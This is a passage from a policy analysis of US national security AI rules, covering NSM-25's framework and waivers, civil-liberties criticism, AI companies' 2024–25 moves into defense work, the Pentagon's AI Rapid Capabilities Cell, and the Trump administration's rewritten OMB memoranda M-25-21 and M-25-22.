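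The agency might also be unable to check for ethnic bias because it has no reliable records of ethnicity, and collecting them would mean gathering more sensitive data on innocent people. The Chief AI Officer could then waive that check on the ground that it would increase the risk to privacy. If the agency feared an imminent attack, the officer could probably waive the realistic test too, as an unacceptable impediment. The agency would not have to tell a wrongly flagged traveler about the model or the waivers. An employee who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system would be more likely to find out, because the framework required agencies to notify staff of such decisions where the law allowed.

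### What agencies did with the rules

Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for both new and existing systems. Because that deadline came after Trump took office, his appointees were responsible for enforcing the practices.

The Pentagon began preparing before the framework's deadline. Within a week of the release, its officials had held a kickoff meeting and counted 66 actions to carry out from the memorandum, the framework and the classified annex, Turner told DefenseScoop. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says the department was writing guidance on how to certify compliance with the minimum practices and compiling an initial list of AI uses. It had no waivers to report under M-24-10.

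The best evidence that agencies adopted the rules comes from the intelligence agencies. Their AI chief, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that a coming directive was meant to last regardless of who was in charge. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required a common set of risk rules for all the intelligence agencies that included at least the framework's restrictions and practices. It also required periodic audits and a central registry of models.

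Under Trump, officials amended the directive to reflect his orders against diversity programs. They removed the role ODNI had originally given the diversity chief but left in the references to NSM-25 and the framework. They had clearly gone through the text and could have cut the safeguards. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026, although a notice on ODNI's *Policies* page in March said that the community's policies were under review. *AI Ethics*, a page on an intelligence community website, still listed the framework in July 2026, a month after Trump rescinded it.

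The Department of Homeland Security issued its own list of prohibited uses in January 2025, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. CDO Magazine reported that the directive also covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems.

These documents show that the rules existed, but not that any agency tested a model or refused to use one because of them. The Pentagon and ODNI were supposed to publish their waiver counts every year, but no count appears to have become public. The civilian record is only a loose guide to national security practice. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few civilian agencies with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

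### The civil-liberties criticism

In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), a legal policy institute, civil society groups asked Biden to use M-24-10 as the baseline and to ensure that Congress and the public could understand how agencies used AI for national security. The groups got much of what they wanted on the baseline but little on transparency.

Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Just Security that the prohibitions were too narrow. An agency that may not target people "solely" for their speech can point to another reason, "however vague or unfounded", and he said the FBI and Homeland Security had long done this. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center agreed. They were right about the wording, as the watchlist example shows. But an agency that avoids a prohibition will often fall under the high-impact rules instead, so the protection depends largely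 on who checks that the agency follows those rules.

Biden himself had worried about enforcement. According to Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024), Sullivan said the president had gone back and forth with his staff for two or three months, and wanted to know how they could be confident of enforcement "through crisis and contingency". The framework relies mainly on officials inside each agency and, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), does not clearly require independent oversight. Toomey noted that the drafters did not even mention the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel doubted that internal offices could do the job, because those at Homeland Security had weak powers and had consistently failed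 to stop abuses such as religious profiling.

Secrecy makes any failure harder to notice. Civilian agencies have to publish their AI inventories, but FedScoop pointed out that national security agencies do not have to publish theirs. Patel added that outsiders cannot tell which set of rules governs a given program. The EFF, a digital rights group, feared that as agencies bought more AI from private companies, classification would hide information about how the models work.

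The third complaint was about waivers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected to each intelligence agency overseeing its own waivers and "grading its own homework". The Brennan Center had already called the "unacceptable impediment" test in the draft of M-24-10 a significant loophole, because agencies could meet it too easily and did not have to report waivers publicly. Biden's officials kept the wording in the framework but added the annual count. That is only a small improvement, because a count of one could mean a document search tool or the watchlist model. Ashley Deeks made a more useful proposal, that the National Security Council lead a review of high-impact operations across agencies. People outside the agency that wanted the tool would then have shared in the decision, though it would have taken longer.

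### Whether the limits slowed adoption

Trump made the opposite criticism when he rescinded the framework. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), he blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", but he gave no examples or figures. The deadline for the minimum practices also fell during his own term, and his officials had more than a year after that to loosen them. The leading AI companies became Pentagon suppliers while the framework was in force, so it did not prevent adoption. It may still have delayed particular uses, since an agency that did everything in the watchlist example properly would probably need months.

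Other Biden officials shared Sullivan's view that clear rules make staff less hesitant. According to Breaking Defense, one told reporters that the restrictions would "accelerate experimentation and adoption". Like Sullivan, they gave no examples. Turner came closest to offering evidence when he said, days after the release, that AI was already getting more attention from Pentagon leaders and that resourcing had improved. But a presidential memorandum could easily have that effect whatever limits came with it.

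The officials' argument also depends on the limits being clear, and only some of them are. The rule that AI may not make the final decision on an asylum claim is clear. It is much less clear whether a tool that summarizes case files "significantly influences" a watchlisting decision, or what counts as a "lawful and justified reason" to read someone's emotions. An analyst who is unsure will still have to ask a lawyer, and may be more cautious than before because there is now a rule to break. The qualifiers that critics saw as loopholes therefore also weaken the case that the rules sped up adoption.

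The available data come from civilian agencies and suggest that both sides exaggerated. In their 2025 compliance plans, agencies cited poor data, inadequate IT infrastructure, a shortage of AI skills and limited resources as barriers, much as they had a year earlier, according to FedScoop. If confusion about the rules or the burden of following them had been the main obstacle, it should have featured more prominently. However, agencies write these plans to show compliance with OMB's rules, so they may have been reluctant to complain about them. Federal agencies also more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, the year OMB issued M-24-10, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The models were improving quickly at the same time, so the growth does not show that the rules helped, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they did much harm. Classified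 work may be different, since the safeguards there come on top of slow security approvals. Neither administration published approval times from before and after the framework.

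## AI companies' defense moves in 2024 and the timing of the memorandum

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military or intelligence work. In the middle of that period, Biden signed NSM-25, which Sullivan called a demand signal. Judging by the dates, most of the companies' changes were probably not responses to the memorandum, though some could have been.

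### Four tests of influence

A directive probably drew a company toward defense work if:

- the company moved after the directive, and long enough after it to have been reacting to it
- the directive opened a route into government work or supplied money for it
- the company or officials cited the directive as a reason
- comparable companies that the directive did not affect acted differently

Suppose the Pentagon had used NSM-25 to fund a trial of language models in January 2025. If one company had dropped its ban on military use in February and said it did so to bid, while a similar company that was ineligible to bid had kept its ban, there would be a strong case that the memorandum influenced company policy.

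Companies negotiate for months before announcing a deal, so a deal announced after a directive may have been under discussion well before it. Their press releases are a poor guide to motive, because a company may cite a directive to look patriotic or leave it out to avoid annoying the next president. Comparing these companies with unaffected ones would be the most informative test, but the leading American developers all faced the same government and could all read the same memorandum.

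### The moves in order

| Date | Company | Move | Reason the company gave | Days from NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Clarity, and existing work with a Pentagon research agency | 288 before |
| June 26, 2024 | Anthropic | Announced exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies | Fitting its terms to agencies' missions and legal powers | 120 before |
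| October 24, 2024 | OpenAI | Published its approach to national security | Democratic leadership in AI; welcomed NSM-25 | Same day |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to defense agencies and contractors | American leadership in open models over China | 11 after |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon | Offered Claude on a classified network | Faster analysis and better-informed decisions | 14 after |
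| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI, with Anduril | Agreed to work on defenses against drones | Protecting troops, and the race with China | 41 after |
| February 4, 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Global competition, and democracies' lead in AI | 103 after |

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the January date but describes the change only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on June 6 with a clause on government contracts that allowed the company to make exceptions. The announcement came later, on June 26, according to Plushcap (2024), which catalogs company blog posts.

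### What OpenAI and Anthropic did before October

OpenAI's old policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The January 2024 version kept a rule against using its services to "develop or use weapons" but no longer ruled out military customers. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The Washington Times (2025) incorrectly reported that OpenAI had also erased its prohibition on weapons development. That prohibition was in the January 2024 policy and is still in the one that took effect in November 2026.

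OpenAI explained the change in a statement carried by Army Technology. A spokesperson said the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was "not clear" whether the ban on military uses allowed such work. Palazzolo saw a larger commercial motive, writing in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could let OpenAI into a lucrative market, since a military can use a chatbot to interpret data or write code without building a weapon.

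By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was seeking defense work. A week before Biden signed NSM-25, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that resells software to the government, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. OpenAI had also just hired the former head of information security at Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts. In August, Microsoft and Palantir had offered defense and intelligence agencies a package for classified use that included OpenAI's GPT-4 model.

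Anthropic moved more narrowly, announcing in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use its Claude models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on weapons design or use, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's own risk scale. Anthropic also put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies, so it had both permissive terms and a sales channel four months before NSM-25.

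### Whether the companies anticipated the memorandum

Biden published the memorandum in October 2024, so it could have influenced what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the first half of that year only if they knew it was coming. He had publicly ordered it in October 2023, 72 days before OpenAI changed its policy. Officials told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that they had spent about a year on the policy process. In June 2024, the month of Anthropic's exceptions, Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff said publicly that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once". CSIS counted American AI companies among those audiences.

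A company that expected the government to start buying frontier models would have had good reason to prepare. Rewriting a usage policy takes little effort, while getting a model onto a classified network can take a long time, so starting early had some value even if the memorandum turned out to be disappointing.

Almost any early move would fit this argument, which makes it weak. It would be more convincing if a company had said it was preparing for the memorandum, or if internal emails or lobbying records showed that it was, but no such evidence appears to be public. Companies also had a more direct signal in August 2023, two months before Biden ordered the memorandum, when the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how the department should use generative AI. For OpenAI in January 2024, an existing DARPA project and a Pentagon task force were surely better reasons to change its rules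 than one paragraph of an executive order about a memorandum that had not yet been written.

The argument is stronger for Anthropic. In June, a draft of the memorandum was due the next month, and Anthropic made its exceptions for intelligence agencies, which Biden had named in the 2023 order. But the clause allowing these exceptions took effect on June 6, so Anthropic must have written it earlier, and the company explained it by the needs of government users in general. Anthropic may well have been anticipating demand from intelligence agencies without giving much thought to the memorandum.

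### What OpenAI said on the day

OpenAI is the only company in the table that publicly tied its defense work to NSM-25 at the time. In a statement on October 24, OpenAI (2024) called the memorandum "an important step forward" and said the new White House framework "opens up the potential to support more national security work" consistent with OpenAI's mission. It suggested logistics, translation, summarizing documents and reducing civilian harm as possible uses.

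This is the best evidence that the memorandum influenced a company, and it suggests that the influence came through something other than money. OpenAI had told its staff and the public that it existed to benefit humanity, so it needed some assurance about what the military would do with its models. Biden's list of prohibited uses offered that assurance. If this explanation is right, the limits that Trump later blamed for slowing adoption may have made at least one supplier more willing to sell.

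However, OpenAI also said in the statement that it had spent "the past several months" developing its own framework for assessing national security partnerships. It listed existing work with DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The company had evidently decided before October 24 to do more of this work, and used the memorandum to explain the decision and perhaps to go further.

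OpenAI's staff and later documents mostly cite reasons other than the memorandum. Katrina Mulligan joined the company in 2024 after working for the Army, ODNI and Obama's National Security Council. She told a 2025 conference of military and intelligence officials that developing AI safely and responsibly "means we have to partner with government," according to The Washington Times. OpenAI's 2026 principles for national security partnerships cite AI capabilities, better safeguards and the global threat environment as reasons for the company's change in approach. The omission of NSM-25 proves little, because a company rarely has much reason to credit a past president's memorandum, but it doesn't support the idea that NSM-25 was decisive.

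Officials were no more specific. Sullivan hoped companies would respond to the demand signal, but he did not name one that had changed course because of it.

### The deals of November and December

Two weeks after the memorandum was signed on October 24, Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude through its software, running on Amazon's cloud. According to the Business Wire release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, the service had gone live earlier in November. Palantir hosted it in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon had probably been working on it for months, since they could hardly have negotiated terms, connected their products and met the security requirements in two weeks.

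In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners that would bring Llama to government agencies. He wrote that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its AI development system and that Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Llama's standard terms prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted, so Meta was making an exception for chosen governments while keeping the ban for everyone else.

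Neither deal used a route that the memorandum had opened. The working group on procurement was not due to be set up until November 23. Anthropic reached the classified network through Palantir's accreditation and Amazon's data centers, and Meta relied on established contractors. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage. For an AI developer without that experience, the quickest solution was to partner with a company that had it, which required no presidential order.

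Neither Meta nor Anthropic's partners mentioned NSM-25 in their announcements, although Meta did cite a directive later. In September 2025, its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) invoked Trump's AI Action Plan and said that the company endorsed it. The 2024 omissions are weaker evidence against NSM-25's influence than this contrast suggests, because Meta published Clegg's post the day before the presidential election and Palantir announced its deal two days after Trump won. A company hoping for years of government business would have been unwise to thank Biden that week. The time needed to arrange the deals is the better reason to doubt the memorandum's influence.

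Some of the press explained Meta's timing differently. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* linked the announcement to news that the Chinese military had used Llama, which anyone can download. Clegg did not mention that news, though he argued at length that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones.

The memorandum is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models to help detect and assess aerial threats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described the partnership as OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense. The companies announced it six weeks after NSM-25, and OpenAI had recently said that the memorandum could lead to more such work. Anduril's release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners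 with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), committed the companies only to "explore" how the models could help, so they may not have needed long to agree on it.

The project also went further than the uses OpenAI had suggested in October. An anti-drone system stops drones, often by destroying them, and OpenAI's policies still prohibited using its technology to destroy property or develop weapons. The partners said the models would synthesize data quickly, reduce the burden on operators and improve their situational awareness. The memorandum may have made OpenAI more comfortable working this close to the limits of its policies, but the companies cited the race with China as the reason for urgency and did not mention the memorandum.

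### Google and the missing comparison

Google revised its AI principles more than three months after NSM-25, so it had time to make the change in response. Its 2018 pledge ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. In *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the revision, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". They cited global competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, but no directive. By then Trump had been in office for two weeks and had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so even a clear sign that Google was responding to Washington would not show whether it was responding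 to Biden or Trump.

It is hard to find a fair comparison for these four companies, which would be a frontier developer with similar models and finances but no prospect of selling to American agencies. Meta offers a partial substitute because it treated several governments alike. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that it gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Biden could not order those governments to adopt AI. He wanted American agencies to cooperate with allies on AI, so these countries were not entirely outside the memorandum's influence, but Meta's decision looks more like a general change of policy than a response to an American order.

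Exposure to the memorandum also doesn't explain why the companies moved at different times. All four were equally free to respond, yet OpenAI and Anthropic moved months before it, Meta moved within days of it, and Google waited until February. Their starting points and commercial partners explain the timing at least as well as the memorandum does. Google, for instance, was already one of the Pentagon's four main cloud suppliers, and the only military work it had ruled out was weapons and certain surveillance, so it had less need to hurry.

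### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

The first sign of money for frontier models after NSM-25 came on December 11, 2024, when the Pentagon launched an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with $100 million. The Chief Digital and AI Office would run it together with the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon uses to work with Silicon Valley. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) gave the division of the budget:

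| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $40 million | Grants for small and nontraditional companies working on generative AI |
| $35 million | Four pilot projects with frontier models, two for military operations and two for office work |
| $20 million | Computing "sandboxes" in which to develop and test models |
| $5 million | More testing of generative AI in the department's regular experiments with military commands |

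Little of this money was likely to go directly to the companies that had changed their policies. The largest share came from a program for small businesses, which had drawn about 400 initial applications. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were to run one sandbox each. That gave Google a direct role and could have helped OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly, since Microsoft resold OpenAI's software and Amazon hosted Claude. The pilots were the most promising part for a frontier developer, but they averaged under $9 million each.

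The sum was also small compared with what the Pentagon was already spending. Lazzaro noted that Kali Hays of Fortune had found in October that the department had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, or at least $332 million in total. The cell's budget was new mainly because it explicitly set aside money for frontier models.

It is doubtful that NSM-25 produced the cell. Radha Plumb, who led the Chief Digital and AI Office, presented it as a way to carry out the recommendations of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon closed the same day. The task force had spent 12 months analyzing hundreds of tasks and had sorted them into 15 areas. Clark gave the same origin in the department's own news report, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid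 Capabilities Cell*, the cell's deputy director called it the "natural evolution" of the task force. The task force also recommended a comprehensive strategy for acquiring generative AI, so the Pentagon had identified on its own the procurement problem that Biden told it to solve.

The funding also predated the memorandum in part, since it came from research budgets for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and fiscal 2024 ended on September 30, before Biden signed. The White House may still have made it easier for officials to prioritize frontier models within existing budgets. Plumb did use a version of Sullivan's railroad comparison, telling reporters that "better brakes make faster trains", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*.

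OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already moved into defense work by the time this money appeared, so the cell could only encourage them to continue. How strongly it did so depended on what followed the pilots. Plumb said that successful projects would receive more funding for wider use, but she would not predict when, because that depended on how well the models performed. She was due to leave with the Biden administration in January. Two of the four sandboxes were not due until the summer, so Trump's appointees would be responsible for them and for any decision to expand the pilots.

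## The first months of the Trump administration and the rewritten OMB rules

Trump's appointees inherited two sets of AI rules, one for national security systems and one for the rest of the government. In their first eleven weeks they rewrote the rules for the rest of the government and, at least on paper, left the national security rules unchanged. For the rest of 2025, Pentagon officials therefore worked under Biden's rules for national security systems, such as a targeting aid, and Trump's rules for other systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions about pay.

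### The two January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on the day of his inauguration through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The new order begins with complaints about diversity programs and border policy. Biden's AI order is the 59th item on its list, in section 2(ggg), according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

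The revocation changed little by itself. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that it nullified the order but did not address what agencies had done under it. M-24-10, for example, remained in force, so agencies still had to follow its minimum practices for risky uses of AI, as they had since December 1.

Trump turned to those leftovers on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", a theme that OMB took up in another memorandum, M-26-04, at the end of the year. The order gave officials three jobs:

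- Three White House advisers, including the national security adviser, had 180 days to write an action plan, which made it due on July 22, 2025.
- The same advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where appropriate.
- OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion on buying AI, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

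The order is short and has no instructions for the Pentagon. Trump did not tell anyone to buy AI, and like Biden, he made his order subject to the availability of appropriations. For defense contractors in January, the order meant that Biden's rules were likely to loosen and that an action plan would follow in the summer.

### What became of NSM-25

Both January orders called for reviews that could have ended NSM-25. In the first, Trump gave the national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend which to rescind, according to a summary by LegisTrack, a website that tracks legislation and executive orders. The review in the second order arguably covered NSM-25 too, because Biden had called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of the order Trump revoked.

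Neither review led to a public decision on NSM-25, which stayed legally in force until June 2026. Agency heads could not withdraw a president's directive, but they could withdraw rules they had written to carry it out. Trump's Executive Order 14179 also gave them a faster option. When officials could not remove an obstacle immediately, they were to provide "all available exemptions" in the meantime. Under the 2024 framework, the obvious exemption was a waiver from an agency's chief AI officer, and the public would see only an annual count of waivers. An agency could therefore have relaxed Biden's safeguards considerably without announcing it.

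The little evidence of how agencies treated the memorandum is mixed. ODNI edited its AI directive to fit Trump's orders on diversity but kept the references to NSM-25. At the end of 2024, the Department of Defense was co-chairing a White House working group that was adapting the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit so other agencies could use it to meet the minimum practices of both M-24-10 and NSM-25. The department does not appear to have reported on that work after Trump took office.

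In a footnote to M-24-10, Biden's OMB listed the policies that govern AI in national security systems, including the memorandum required by section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110. Trump's OMB kept most of the footnote in M-25-21, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, ODNI's ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons, but dropped the memorandum. OMB had to change the old wording because it cited a revoked order, but it could have named the memorandum directly as NSM-25, which had existed for five months by then.

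The most likely explanation is that nobody in the White House still championed NSM-25, but its instructions on buying frontier models suited Trump well enough that there was no rush to repeal it. Companies could no longer rely on the memorandum to predict what the government would do. Its safeguards still applied in theory, but the officials who had called it a demand signal were gone.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

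OMB issued both replacement memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days late. Biden's budget director, Young (2024), had set out his administration's rules on using AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). Her successor, Vought (2025), rescinded them and set out Trump's rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

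The White House announced that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", in a fact sheet carried by the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*. Brookings saw continuity, and the texts mostly support Brookings:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" AI and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
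| Chief AI officer | Within 60 days | Within 60 days; agencies may keep the one they have |
| Governance board | Within 60 days, under the deputy secretary; meets at least twice a year | Within 90 days, under an official of the same rank; no minimum number of meetings |
| Public AI strategy from large agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
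| Deadline for the practices | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer only, reported to OMB within 30 days | The same |

So much survived partly because Congress had required it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue such guidance and agencies to publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036. Another law requires the yearly inventories of AI uses. Trump had also signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020, which Vought cited repeatedly. Some of what looked like Biden's policy in 2024 had therefore begun in Trump's first term.

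The most visible change was that Vought merged Young's two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into one called high-impact AI. Young had defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. Safety-impacting AI was AI that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Vought kept the "principal basis" test. He dropped the environment and no longer mentioned elections by name, but the new category otherwise covers roughly the same uses. He also stated that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having someone approve the output.

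Vought cut less than the drop from fifteen practices to seven suggests, because he merged several of them. Agencies must still test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, have that assessment reviewed by someone who did not develop the system, train the operators, monitor performance and provide human oversight. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

Most of the real cuts are to protections for people affected by AI. Suppose an AI program that the Army uses to screen applications for civilian jobs on a base rejects a qualified applicant. Under M-24-10, the Army had to check whether the program performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, tell rejected applicants that AI had been used against them, and let them opt out where practicable. Under M-25-21, the applicant should have access to human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate",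 but the Army doesn't have to reveal that it used a program, so few applicants will know to appeal. Vought kept some protection against discrimination by requiring agencies to describe any data on legally protected groups and watch for violations of civil rights law.

Vought also moved decisions closer to the people who want the technology. OMB lists types of AI that agencies must presume to be risky, such as tools for medical diagnosis or hiring. Under Young's rules, only the chief AI officer could decide that a tool on the list was not risky, and had to send OMB the evidence within 30 days. Under Vought's rules, another "appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Vought wanted officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept the risks of AI, and encouraged agencies to choose people accountable for the mission's outcome. These officials understand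 the job best, but a delay to the tool also hurts them most.

The waiver provision barely changed. Vought kept the "unacceptable impediment" ground that the Brennan Center had called a loophole. The exemption for pilots may matter more. It lets an agency try out a high-impact tool on a limited scale without completing all the safeguards, and the rules set no numerical limit on either scale or duration.

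### From M-24-18 to M-25-22

Biden's rules on buying AI had only just begun to take full effect when OMB replaced them. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) is dated September 24, 2024, and the White House announced it on October 3 (*OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). Agencies had until December 1 to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. For other AI contracts, the rules applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, eleven days before the replacement.

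The replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) by Vought (2025), is 13 pages long. Its predecessor, by Young, was 36 pages, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024). The main aims are nearly the same. Young and Vought both wanted agencies to bring different kinds of experts into purchasing, manage risk and performance, and keep the market competitive, though they listed these aims in a different order. The two memos also use the same definition of "interoperability", the ability of systems to work together.

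Both administrations worried about *vendor lock-in*, when switching suppliers becomes too expensive or difficult. An agency might spend two years adapting one company's model to its records and then find that it can't move the results to a rival's system. Vought told agencies to address lock-in at every stage of a purchase. They should look for signs of it during product demonstrations and ask for portable data and models in the solicitation. The contract must include protections, such as government rights to code and models produced under it. As a contract nears its end, the agency should work with the vendor to transfer what it needs.

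Other terms would also make a sale less attractive to an AI company. Contracts must permanently prohibit vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly consents. Agencies must be able to keep testing the product after they buy it, using data the vendor has not seen. These demands are sensible for a customer worried about quality and dependence, and they show that Trump's OMB wanted faster purchases without giving suppliers everything they might like.

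The clearest new element was a preference for American products. Vought wrote that it is US policy to buy American and to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with applicable law. M-24-10 had no such preference in its procurement advice, which instead recommended that agencies consider the energy use and carbon emissions of large models. Vought did not set a quota or define American AI, though a definition would have been useful because a model can have American developers, foreign investors and chips made in Taiwan. The preference probably affected few purchases of frontier models, because the leading suppliers to the government were already American, but it gave those suppliers some assurance that agencies would not switch to a cheap Chinese model.

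Vought rescinded M-24-18 immediately, but its replacement, M-25-22, applies only to solicitations issued, and contract extensions exercised, from September 30, 2025. Neither memorandum applied if an agency opened and closed a competition for an AI contract that summer. The agency still had to follow the general procurement rules and, for high-impact uses, prepare for M-25-21.

M-25-21 and M-25-22 also define high-impact AI slightly differently. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a serious decision. A footnote in M-25-22 repeats the definition but changes the phrase to "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing official who relied on the footnote would apply the safeguards to fewer products. The change looks like a drafting mistake, since the footnote is presented as the same definition.

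### How the rules reach the Pentagon

None of the four memoranda covers AI that an agency uses, or buys for use, as a component of a national security system. Both administrations worded this exemption almost identically. Intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon, have a broader exemption. The memoranda on buying do not apply to them, and they are exempt from the minimum practices even on ordinary office systems, although OMB encourages them to follow those practices.

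The remaining Pentagon systems fall under OMB's rules. The table applies the definitions to some examples as things stood in mid-2025:

| System | Rules that applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions about pay on an unclassified network | OMB's | Probably not high-impact, so few safeguards required |
| Program screening applicants for civilian jobs | OMB's | Presumed high-impact |
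| Tool helping to diagnose patients in a military hospital | OMB's | Presumed high-impact |
| Targeting aid in an Army headquarters | The 2024 framework | Exempt from OMB's rules |
| Writing assistant at a defense intelligence agency, on an unclassified network | ODNI's directive | Exempt from OMB's minimum practices and buying rules |

Biden's officials had modeled the 2024 framework on M-24-10, but Trump's officials changed the civilian rules without changing the framework. As a result, on paper, the Pentagon still had to check whether a watchlisting model performed differently across demographic groups, but no longer had to do so for a hiring program.

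Congress exempted the Pentagon from the public inventory in which other agencies list each use of AI. M-24-10 still required it to publish yearly totals, including how many of its uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the minimum practices. M-25-21 has no such requirement, but OMB could still ask for totals in its annual instructions, because a note at the end of the memorandum exempts the department only from listing "individual use cases". Both memoranda also exempt the Pentagon from describing its most important AI uses in its public strategy.

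The Department of Defense published its compliance plan for M-24-10 on September 24, 2024, the last day allowed. In a later statement, it reported that it was identifying uses that might affect rights or safety. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, whose head is also the department's chief AI officer, planned to finish checking its approach by January 10, 2025. The only products the statement mentions in connection with compliance are medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration, which the Pentagon was working with other agencies to bring under the rules. These devices illustrate the kind of AI that OMB governs in the department, which can matter a great deal to patients but isn't what Sullivan had in mind when he talked about a race with China.

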